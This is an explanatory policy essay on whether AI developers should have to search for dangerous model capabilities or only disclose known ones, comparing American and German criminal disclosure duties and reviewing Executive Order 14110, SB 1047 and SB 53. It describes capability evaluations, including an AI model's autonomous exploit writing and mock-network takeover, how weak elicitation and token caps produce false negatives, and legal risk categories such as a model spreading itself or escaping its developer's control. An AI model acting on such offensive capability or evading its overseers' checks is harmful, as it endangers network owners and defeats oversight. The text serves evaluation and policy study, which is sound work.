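# Should AI developers be required to search for dangerous capabilities, or only to disclose those they know of?

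## Why a developer may not know what its model can do

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Laws mostly identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Some of their models' capabilities are dangerous, meaning that they could cause or enable severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. To bring such capabilities to light before a model's release, a legislature can require the developer to disclose those it already knows of, or it can also require the developer to search for them. Criminal procedure has examples of both duties. American prosecutors must hand over evidence the state holds that favours the accused, while German prosecutors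 must look for evidence both for and against the accused.

The choice would matter much less if developers reliably knew what they had made. Often they don't, because of the way they make it.

### Abilities that nobody wrote in

The programmers of a payroll system can list its functions because they wrote them, but a language model acquires its abilities through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Numbers called "weights" set those strengths. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. For a language model, the task at this stage can be as simple as predicting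 the next word. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they don't. The result is an enormous file of numbers. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and no one can yet read a dependable list of abilities from the weights.

OpenAI's chief scientist made much the same point in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) wrote that the many techniques aimed at specific capabilities in modern AI mostly harness what comes out of a simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He acknowledged that from afar, these techniques might make modern AI look like older software.

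Developers do have one good gauge of that process, called loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. It is also a single number for general strength, so it doesn't show which particular skills a model has. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, while specific abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes improved quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute whether such jumps are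 real, but even steady improvement in an ability will surprise a company that isn't measuring it.

A more recent case comes from computer security. To break into a system, an attacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI treats these as separate skills in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who tested it for the company, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that they had not explicitly trained it for this, and that the skills came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They also had Mythos Preview and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice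 in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Extrapolating from earlier models did not reliably predict what newer ones could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

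So the developer has to test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that only testing tells developers what they have built, "and sometimes not even then". Anderljung and colleagues note that a general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that testing all of them is nearly impossible. After release, users discovered much of what people know about earlier models, including that asking a model to reason step by step could make it markedly better at a problem. A released model can also gain abilities when customers train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools.

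### What a test involves

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, and how well. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk. Many developers set out these responses in a safety framework, a published document on how they assess and manage severe risks from their models.

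The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example for biological weapons. Novices try to carry out the core steps of an attack in a harmless simulation, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

The procedure is easier to follow in a security test, because a computer can stand in for the victim. In the simplest kind, a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of data, the "flag", in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such exercises test skills in isolation, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so AISI built a mock company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking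 it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. It drew no conclusion about well-defended systems, because the mock network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

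Any such score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up a task, tools such as a command line or internet access, several attempts from which the tester keeps the best, software that guides the model through repeated rounds of work, and groups of copies of the model that criticise one another. According to research AISI cites, these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A tester who skips them may learn only what a careless user could do with the model.

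A test can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. Evaluators cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models at the time, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of security task they could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. If a model's score is still rising when the tester stops, that score is a lower bound on its ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it past a threshold that matters for a release decision.

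Weak elicitation can cause a false negative, where a test shows no dangerous capability although the model has one. Sometimes evaluators can see that a failure is uninformative. For example, Mythos Preview did not complete a second AISI simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems it had to get through first. AISI therefore did not treat the result as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

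### Who knows, and what each duty would bring out

If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer's leaders may know about it, someone below them may know but not have told them, or nobody may know because nobody looked.

Often a developer's leadership knows what its model can do, and the problem is only that outsiders don't. Developers know what safety problems came up in development and how their models did on internal tests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of this stays undisclosed, partly for legitimate commercial reasons. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the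 grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

An engineer or a small team may also know of a capability that nobody else at the company knows about. Getting a striking result no longer takes a specialist. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Nothing in their account suggests that the company's leadership was unaware of this. But an engineer elsewhere could get the same result, mention it to two colleagues and go back to work, perhaps assuming that somebody on the safety team had already seen it.

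When nobody has looked, no memo or test log records the capability, and an honest answer from every employee would leave it undiscovered.

Each of these situations calls for a different legal duty:

- A *possession-only duty* obliges the leadership to disclose what it already holds. It does not oblige anyone to produce new information.
- A *duty to gather* obliges the leadership to collect what others in the organisation already know, and to disclose that too.
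- An *active-search duty* obliges someone to investigate, and so to produce information that nobody yet has.

Suppose a developer, Calder, is about to release a model called Heron, which has three dangerous capabilities that Calder knows about to different degrees. In a trial, novices with Heron's help completed a simulated weapons protocol twice as often as those without it, and Calder's chief executive has read the results. One of Calder's engineers has used Heron to write a working exploit for a common office router, but the record is in a team folder that no manager has opened. Heron can also take over a mock company network from start to finish if given 40 million tokens. Calder's testers never saw it do this because they stopped every run at 2 million tokens, when it had completed only a handful of steps.

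If developers must disclose only the dangerous capabilities they know of, the public learns about the biology trial. It also learns that Heron got only a few steps into a network attack, which is accurate but will mislead many readers. The router exploit does not appear because the people who sign the disclosure have never heard of it.

Under a duty to gather, Calder has to question its staff and go through its records. This reveals the router exploit but not the full network attack, because no one has seen Heron carry out that attack. An attentive reader of the test logs might still suspect that Heron could do it, if the logs show that it was making progress when the testers stopped it.

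An active-search duty would require a proper attempt at the network attack, but the result would depend on how much effort the duty demanded. Runs of 10 million tokens would miss the capability that runs of 50 million would reveal, and the public would get a false negative backed by a legally required search.

The two duties also differ in what a reader can infer when a developer reports no dangerous capabilities. If Calder has to disclose only the capabilities it knows of, it may have tested for a year or not at all, and a reader can't tell which unless the law also makes Calder describe its tests. After a required search, the same report is some evidence that the model has no such capabilities, and that evidence is stronger the better the search was.

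In practice, the boundaries are less clear than in the definitions. A company's knowledge is spread across people and files, so a statute has to specify whose knowledge counts. If it counts what every employee knows, a possession-only duty becomes very close to a duty to gather. Calder's capped test is also hard to classify, because the company has the score but does not know that it is too low.

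Someone other than the developer could also do the search. The developer has the model, the staff who built it and the records of its training, but a law could assign the search to private evaluators or to a government body such as AISI, which ran its own tests on a model made by Anthropic. A legislature therefore has to decide which duty should apply before a model's release (to disclose, to gather or to search) and whether the developer or an outsider should carry out any search.

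## The American and German rules in criminal cases

Criminal courts have applied these duties for decades, and in some cases later events showed what a rule had failed to uncover. The American rule is somewhat wider than a duty only to disclose, because prosecutors must also gather what the police know.

### What American prosecutors must hand over

The American rule comes from a line of U.S. Supreme Court decisions from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) to *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said that his companion had done the killing. The prosecution withheld from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion admitted this. The Court held that a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence, even in good faith, violates the constitutional right to due process if the evidence is "material" to guilt or punishment.

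*Brady* dealt with evidence that the defence had asked for. In 1976 the Court extended the duty to some evidence that nobody had requested, and in *United States v. Bagley* (1985) it settled that favourable evidence is "material" if there is a "reasonable probability" that the trial would have ended differently had the defence known of it. The defendant has to show only that the missing evidence undermines confidence in the verdict, not that he would probably have gone free.

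Under the test, prosecutors still do not violate the Constitution by withholding an item that would have helped the defence a little, and the Court has never required them to open their whole file. The American Bar Association's professional standards call for more disclosure. Prosecutors also have to apply the test themselves, before trial, to material that the defence has not seen.

*Kyles* raised the further problem that some of the evidence may never have reached the prosecutor. In September 1984 a man shot Dolores Dye, aged 60, in a supermarket car park in New Orleans and drove away in her red Ford. Six witnesses gave the police descriptions that differed on the gunman's height, age, build and hair. Two days later an informant known as Beanie, who had Dye's car, told the police that he had bought it from Curtis Kyles. He changed his story several times, asked whether he would go to jail,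 and suggested that Dye's purse might turn up in Kyles's rubbish. The police found the purse there and the murder weapon behind Kyles's stove. Kyles argued that Beanie had planted both.

Before the trial, Kyles's lawyer asked for any favourable evidence, and the prosecution replied that there was "no exculpatory evidence of any nature". But the state had the six witness statements, Beanie's contradictory accounts on tape and in a signed statement, and a list of the cars parked at the scene on the night of the murder. Kyles's car was not on the list, yet prosecutors told the jury that a car in a blurry photograph of the scene was his. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, but a second convicted him, and he received a death sentence.

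Louisiana argued that it should not be held responsible for failing to disclose evidence that only the police had known about. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five votes to four, and gave Kyles a new trial. It held that a prosecutor "has a duty to learn of any favorable evidence known to the others" acting for the government in the case, including the police. The Court reasoned that prosecutors can set up procedures for getting this information, and that excusing those who don't would leave the police to decide what a fair trial requires. It also required prosecutors to weigh all the undisclosed evidence together, since pieces that matter little individually can together change the verdict.

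The duty to "learn of" evidence covers only what somebody on the government's side already knows, so it requires prosecutors to gather information rather than investigate. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this a "search duty" in its guidance, but the search is of colleagues' files and memories. Under the guidance, the team that federal prosecutors must ask usually includes the agents and police officers in the district who are working on the case.

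In *Brady's Blind Spot*, Abel describes state laws and local policies that keep prosecutors from gathering evidence in police personnel files, such as records of misconduct that might discredit an officer's testimony. Prosecutors in those places cannot fully carry out the duty, even if they are willing.

A rule like the one in *Kyles* would require Calder, the imaginary developer, to disclose the router exploit even if nobody had told the company's leaders about it.

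### Evidence that nobody has tested

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) concerned evidence when nobody knew what it would have shown. In October 1983 a man abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Arizona. The police refrigerated the samples a doctor took but left the boy's clothing at room temperature. The boy picked out Larry Youngblood from a set of photographs. A police criminologist checked the samples for signs of an assault, as was standard, but at first ran no other tests. A later test of the swab failed to detect the attacker's blood group. The criminologist did not examine the clothing until January 1985, and he could not get a blood group from that either. At the trial, experts testified that prompt tests on properly stored samples might have cleared Youngblood completely. The jury convicted him.

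An Arizona appeals court threw out the conviction because the police had let the evidence spoil, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that police who fail to preserve evidence that might have been useful violate due process only if the defendant can show that they acted in bad faith. It also rejected the suggestion that the police had to use a newer test, because they "do not have a constitutional duty to perform any particular tests". The Court compared the case to a drunk-driving prosecution based on what an officer saw. The driver can tell the jury that a breathalyser might have cleared him, but the officer did not have to use one.

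A prosecutor who withholds known, material evidence therefore violates the Constitution whatever the motive, but police who lose untested evidence violate it only if they acted in bad faith. The Court tied bad faith to what the police knew about the evidence's value at the time, and police who have run no tests will usually know very little. Both courts found no sign of bad faith in Tucson. But under this rule, an officer who suspected that a test result would be unwelcome would be safer not having the test done.

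Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not with so broad a rule, argued that the loss of the evidence had done little harm. Police who are still looking for an attacker want good evidence at least as much as any future defendant does. The trial judge had also told the jurors they could infer that any evidence the state had lost would have hurt its case. None of them drew that inference. Stevens took this to mean that the other evidence was overwhelming and that the lost evidence was very unlikely to have helped Youngblood.

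He was wrong about that. In 2000, at the request of Youngblood's lawyers, the police tested the degraded samples with new DNA technology, and the results cleared Youngblood. He left prison that August. The DNA profile later matched Walter Cruise, who was already in prison in Texas for other crimes. Cruise was convicted of the assault in 2002 and sentenced to 24 years.

Youngblood's case is weaker support for a search duty than it first appears. In 1983 the police did not have the technology that later cleared him, and running every test they did have might have produced only a blood group, or nothing. His own expert had access to the swab and the clothing but chose not to test them. The case is better evidence that people are poor at guessing what an untested sample contains, since the jurors convicted him even after hearing experts say that the sample might clear him.

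The duty narrows further after a conviction becomes final. According to a summary of the law by the American Inns of Court (2012), an association of lawyers and judges, the Supreme Court indicated in a 2009 case that *Brady* does not require the government to keep seeking and developing favourable evidence at that stage.

Calder's model, Heron, can take over a company network, but nobody has discovered this. Much as with the boy's clothing, a rule modelled on American law would not require Calder to find out.

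### The German duty to look both ways

German prosecutors must investigate as soon as they learn of a suspected offence. Section 160(2) of the *German Code of Criminal Procedure*, in the official translation, requires them "to ascertain both incriminating and exonerating circumstances". They must also secure any evidence that might otherwise be lost. This second duty would have covered the clothing in the Youngblood case, and it does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Prosecutors can summon witnesses, demand information from other authorities and direct the police to investigate.

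German trial judges have their own duty under section 244(2) to take evidence, on their own initiative, on every fact relevant to the decision. In an American trial the two sides choose what to present, whereas in Germany the presiding judge questions the defendant and takes the evidence, and the judges are supposed to pursue anything the prosecutors missed. The defence can also apply for a particular piece of evidence, such as an expert's examination. The court may refuse only on grounds listed in the code, for example that the fact is irrelevant or already proved, or that the court itself has the necessary expertise. A defendant who can't afford a laboratory test can therefore get the court to order one.

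Section 147 then lets defence lawyers read the file and view the physical evidence. Prosecutors can restrict access that would jeopardise an open investigation, but they can never withhold expert opinions. German law has no counterpart to the "reasonable probability" test. The defence lawyer reads the file and decides what is useful, which in the United States is largely the prosecutor's decision.

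Each rule suits the rest of its legal system. American trials are adversarial, so the law expects defence lawyers to interview witnesses, hire experts and look for whatever the state has missed. If they do, the state can leave part of the search to them. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasised that Youngblood's expert could have run tests. But defence lawyers may lack the time or resources to investigate for themselves, as Turner points out in *Plea bargaining and disclosure in Germany and the United States*.

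Germany relies instead on a single official inquiry, and the defence is not expected to run a second one. If the official investigators looked only for evidence of guilt, nobody would be looking for evidence of innocence. Grunewald (2014) argues in *Comparing Injustices* that German law protects the search for the truth throughout the criminal process, including after the verdict, whereas truth matters much less in the design of the US system. England has adversarial trials but also requires investigators to follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, so a duty of this kind does not depend on having German-style courts.

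### How well the German duty works

Section 160 sets no penalty for a breach. If a prosecutor has looked only for evidence of guilt, the defendant's main recourse is to ask the court for the missing evidence, which requires some idea of what is missing.

Prosecutors also depend on the police. In Germany, the police take the first steps of the investigation in roughly 80 percent of cases, according to Siegismund. By the time a prosecutor reads the file, officers have usually decided whom to interview and what to write down, so even an open-minded prosecutor will miss a witness whom nobody questioned.

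Over the past two decades, several American states have given defendants much wider access to the prosecution's file, which brings them closer to German practice. But the file contains only what somebody put into it, so Turner argues that the United States needs more detailed rules on what the police must collect and record. She also recommends that investigations be complete, where possible, before plea negotiations begin.

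Turner finds that the German system compares well on access to evidence. Many American jurisdictions require prosecutors to disclose certain evidence before a trial but not before a guilty plea, although most convictions come from guilty pleas. About 13 percent of the wrongful convictions uncovered in the United States followed guilty pleas. German defence lawyers can read the whole investigative file before they negotiate, and Turner reports that this has not made bargaining unworkable or put witnesses at undue risk.

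Bargaining puts pressure on the duty to search, because the attraction of a deal is that it saves the court some fact-finding. German judges and lawyers began making such deals informally, and the legislature wrote them into the code in 2009. The country's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2013 (Weigend and Turner, *The Constitutionality of Negotiated Criminal Judgments in Germany*). Under the statute, the court must still establish the truth even when the parties have agreed on a sentence, but a busy judge who already has a confession has good reason to read that requirement narrowly.

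Grunewald recounts the case of Rudolf Rupp, in which the duty failed altogether. Rupp, a Bavarian farmer, drove home drunk from a bar one night in October 2001 and disappeared. Villagers gossiped that his family had killed him and fed him to the animals. In January 2004 the police searched the farm and found no trace of blood, but during interrogation his wife, his two daughters and the elder daughter's fiancé all confessed to killing him. They described cutting up the body for the dogs. None of the four had an IQ above 70, and all of them withdrew their confessions once they had lawyers. The court convicted them anyway and sentenced the wife and the fiancé to eight and a half years each.

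In March 2009 firefighters pulled Rupp's Mercedes out of the Danube with his body, intact, behind the wheel. The first court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the confessions might be false about the dogs but still true about the killing. A higher court ordered a new trial, which ended in acquittals. The judges still said they believed one or more of the defendants had been involved in Rupp's death, though it could not be proved.

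Nobody knows how often this happens. Grunewald cites a judge on Germany's highest criminal court who estimated that more than a quarter of all felony convictions are wrongful. The judge gave no statistics to support the figure, and a former president of the same court criticised the method. Grunewald thinks that the German system is better equipped than the American one to filter out innocent people, but that systems of its type may be especially prone to tunnel vision, in which investigators settle on a suspect and stop considering alternatives.

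Experiments can test, under more controlled conditions, whether officials with a duty of objectivity can carry it out. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, gave eight scenarios to 40 prosecutors in Sweden, where the law also requires prosecutors to be objective. In some scenarios the prosecutors decided whether to arrest a suspect, and in others they learned of a colleague's decision. They then rated how trustworthy the suspect's statement was and how strong the evidence was, including new, ambiguous evidence, and decided whether to prosecute and what to investigate next.

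The prosecutors' judgments were reasonably balanced until they brought charges, after which they leaned towards confirming guilt. A comparison group of 60 law and psychology students leaned that way about arrested suspects throughout. Professional training or experience may help, at least until the prosecutor has publicly taken a side. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, so the experiment cannot establish how large the shift would be in a real prosecution.

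A newer experiment tested whether instructions can counteract bias among the police, who do most of the searching for evidence. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the file of a real Dutch murder case in which the courts had convicted an innocent man. The researchers asked some participants to name the likeliest culprit and others to reconstruct what might have happened. All then received new evidence, including a work record showing that the suspect had at most seven minutes to find two children, commit the crime and flee. Half had to list how the new evidence supported their first answer, and the other half how it contradicted that answer. Finally, all participants rated the suspect's guilt from 0 to 100 and proposed three next steps for the investigation.

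The instructions did not change the guilt ratings, but they did change the next steps participants proposed. Those who had looked for contradictions suggested more steps that could prove their theory wrong, and those who had reconstructed events suggested more steps based on the evidence. The second result may be more relevant to a duty to search, since such a duty governs where people look. But most participants were still in training, and their average age was 25. The file may also not have misled people much. In a pilot, 36 people rated the suspect's guilt at 51 on average and an unknown person's at 41.

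After the real case, the Dutch police introduced a procedure in which an investigator from outside the team challenges its conclusions. Lenz and colleagues cite evidence that this procedure can encourage critical thinking, but that its effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team's leader is to criticism.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI developers

Prosecutors and frontier developers are each in the best position to look for something they may prefer not to find. A prosecutor can call on the police and their laboratory, but a test that clears the accused may lose the prosecutor the case. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or add expensive safeguards. Outsiders mostly see what the prosecutor or developer decides to show them. The U.S. Supreme Court made prosecutors responsible for weighing undisclosed evidence because nobody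 else could know what it was. A developer makes the same kind of judgment when it decides which test results are serious enough to disclose, and it has a similar interest in the outcome.

That interest is not constant, however. Justice Stevens's point about police who do not yet have a suspect also applies to developers. Early on, a company wants to know everything its model can do, because the results guide its research and it can sell some of the same abilities. A model that can break into networks, for example, can also help customers find weaknesses in their own. The reasons for not looking grow as a release date approaches. The Swedish prosecutors became less balanced after committing to a charge, and a company may well do the same after announcing a launch, although a study of forty prosecutors reading scenarios cannot establish that. If so, a law would produce better searches by requiring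 them before the announcement.

#### The developer as suspect

In another respect, the developer is more like the accused than the prosecutor. A prosecutor investigates what somebody else did, while a developer investigates its own product and may face lawsuits, restrictions or lost sales because of what it finds. Under German law, suspects have no such duty to investigate themselves. They may remain silent, and the duty to search falls on a public official with no financial stake in the result. A statute that applied the wording of section 160(2) to developers would leave out the impartial investigator on whom the German system relies. A duty on a government body to examine the model would be a closer parallel to German law.

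In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from being compelled to incriminate themselves, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have this privilege. It reasoned that the privilege is personal, and that a corporation gets its existence and powers from the state, which keeps the right to find out whether it has abused them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that an employee who holds a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. Calder's engineers could still decline to give testimony that might convict them of a crime, but Calder could not use the privilege to withhold its test logs. The privilege therefore does not prevent the government from requiring American companies to search for dangerous capabilities, although the conflict of interest remains.

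#### Where the search begins and ends

The German duty also has a starting point and a boundary that AI testing lacks. It starts when prosecutors learn of a suspected offence, and the court's inquiry covers only the offence and the people named in the charges. Training a powerful model is not an offence, so a law that made developers test every frontier model before release would require a search without any suspicion, more like a vehicle inspection than a criminal investigation. Whether a model could help anyone, by any method, to cause severe harm is also a much broader question than whether a particular man shot Dolores Dye. The American justices were unwilling to make police keep everything that might conceivably matter in a case, and a model can be tested in far more ways than a swab can. A legislature would have to set the limits itself, perhaps by listing the capabilities to look for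 and the effort to spend on each.

It could also borrow the German trigger and require a search only when there is some sign of danger. Logs showing that Heron was still making progress when its testers stopped it would then be enough to require a longer run, much as a suspicious death is enough to open an investigation. This would require less work than testing for everything, but it would miss any capability that nobody had seen signs of. It would also give developers a reason to keep tests too short to reveal any signs.

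#### Nobody on the other side

American law can require relatively little of prosecutors because the defence has the job of looking for evidence. Youngblood's lawyers had an expert with access to the samples. The people a new AI model might endanger have no such representative. Before release they cannot examine the model, and most don't know it exists. Outside testers could do some of a defence lawyer's work if they had access to the model. Without them, a disclosure rule modelled on *Brady* would give developers the prosecutor's limited duty but no opponent to make it tolerable. Users do probe a model thoroughly once it is on sale, but by then anyone who wants to misuse it can probe it too.

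The two settings also differ in how far a mistake can be corrected. Courts eventually freed Youngblood and acquitted Rupp's family, though they could not give back the years in prison. The *Brady* rule relies on mistakes being correctable, since a court applies it after a trial has ended and orders a new one if the missing evidence might have changed the result. A developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, sometimes before it has done much harm. But it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and no court can undo the spread of a pathogen. This is a strong reason to search before release and not only disclose. How strong depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and whether a search would reveal the danger in time. Criminal procedure does not help answer either question.

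#### Reassuring findings

German prosecutors must look for exonerating as well as incriminating evidence, so an equivalent duty for AI developers would cover reassuring as well as alarming findings. Prosecutors who have settled on a suspect need reminding to look for signs of innocence, but developers with a product to sell are more tempted to overlook signs of danger. Even so, requiring developers to look for reassuring evidence would be useful.

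The doubled success rate in Calder's biology trial could mean a rise from 40 percent to 80, or from 2 percent to 4. The simulation may have left out the step at which most real attempts fail, or an ordinary search engine might have helped the novices just as much. Calder could report the doubling and stop there if its duty were to look only for danger. A two-way duty would require it to run the comparison with the search engine and publish the result, whatever it was. Likewise, if Heron still could not take over the network after 50 million tokens and a serious effort at elicitation, Calder would have to report that failure and the amount of effort behind it, so that readers could distinguish it from a failure after 2 million tokens.

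## What AI laws now require developers to look for

A few words can determine whether an AI law requires developers to search for dangerous capabilities. A requirement to report the results of "any" tests applies only to companies that have run some, while a requirement to test applies to every company the law covers. Current laws contain both kinds of clause, sometimes a few lines apart. Two earlier American attempts, neither now in force, show the difference most clearly.

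### An order to report and a bill to investigate

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies building the most powerful models. At first, this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The companies had to report how their models performed in red-team testing, in which testers try to draw out flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

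That section of the order did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report. The wording for the period after the guidance was written as if companies would be testing, and the Commerce Department might have tried to use it to impose a firmer duty. The order itself required only disclosure, much like the *Brady* rule. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

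California's legislature tried to impose a much more demanding requirement in 2024. A late version of *SB 1047* required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to complete the assessment before releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

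The developer then had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Its testing procedure had to cover what people might do with the model after modifying it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

This duty required developers to search for dangerous capabilities but let them design the search, subject to a standard of reasonable care. A court judging that care could consider the "quality and rigor" of the company's investigation and compare its safety protocol with those of companies with similar models. Calder, the imaginary developer that stopped its network-attack tests at 2 million tokens, would have had trouble justifying that limit if its competitors were running tests to 50 million. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent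 of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature, convened a group of experts to work out a different approach. The state's next bill dropped the explicit requirement that developers assess their models.

### California's self-written search

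The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable, although a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

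A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

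The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute does not set those thresholds or prescribe any test, number of attempts or level of elicitation.

A developer probably could not comply by promising to do nothing. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no method of assessment would be unlikely to qualify. But a developer can promise very little. Calder could write that it tests for network attacks with runs of up to 2 million tokens, do so, and remain within the law while missing what Heron can do. A competitor that promised 50 million tokens and stopped at 2 million would be in breach, even though it had looked just as hard as Calder.

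SB 53 thus makes a company's own promise enforceable, which goes further than a duty to disclose only known dangers but not nearly as far as SB 1047 would have gone. A developer can also weaken its promise. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

The law does let outsiders infer more from a developer's silence. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far it involved outside evaluators. A reader can at least tell whether Calder tested Heron. How much else the reader learns depends on how detailed the summary is and what the company redacts, which it may do to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

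SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Calder's report that Heron completed only a few steps of a network attack would be true, but it leaves out that the model was still making progress when the testers stopped. A court would have to decide whether that omission was reasonable.

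#### Risks inside the company

SB 53 has a second reporting rule, closer to the 2023 order, for models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use.

The word "any" means that a company that has made assessments can't report only the reassuring ones, but a company that has made none has nothing to report. The framework clause partly fills this gap, since one of the ten matters it covers is how the developer assesses and manages risk from internal use. If Calder commits to monthly assessments in its framework, it has to carry them out and summarise them for the state. If it commits only to a brief yearly review, the state may have little to read for most of the year.

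Lawmakers weakened this part of the bill before passing it. Amendments listed in the analysis for the California Legislature replaced public disclosure of the internal assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030, but the final law has no such requirement.

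#### What the staff know

The whistleblower rules impose a slight duty to gather information. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers to the company. It must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

SB 53's reporting channel would probably not bring out the exploit that one of Calder's engineers wrote with Heron's help. The channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers information that they believe shows a specific and substantial danger. The engineer may not have that kind of job, and may see no danger worth reporting. SB 53 requires a company's leaders to listen if somebody speaks up, but not to ask employees what they know, as American prosecutors have had to ask the police since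 *Kyles*.

### When the clock starts

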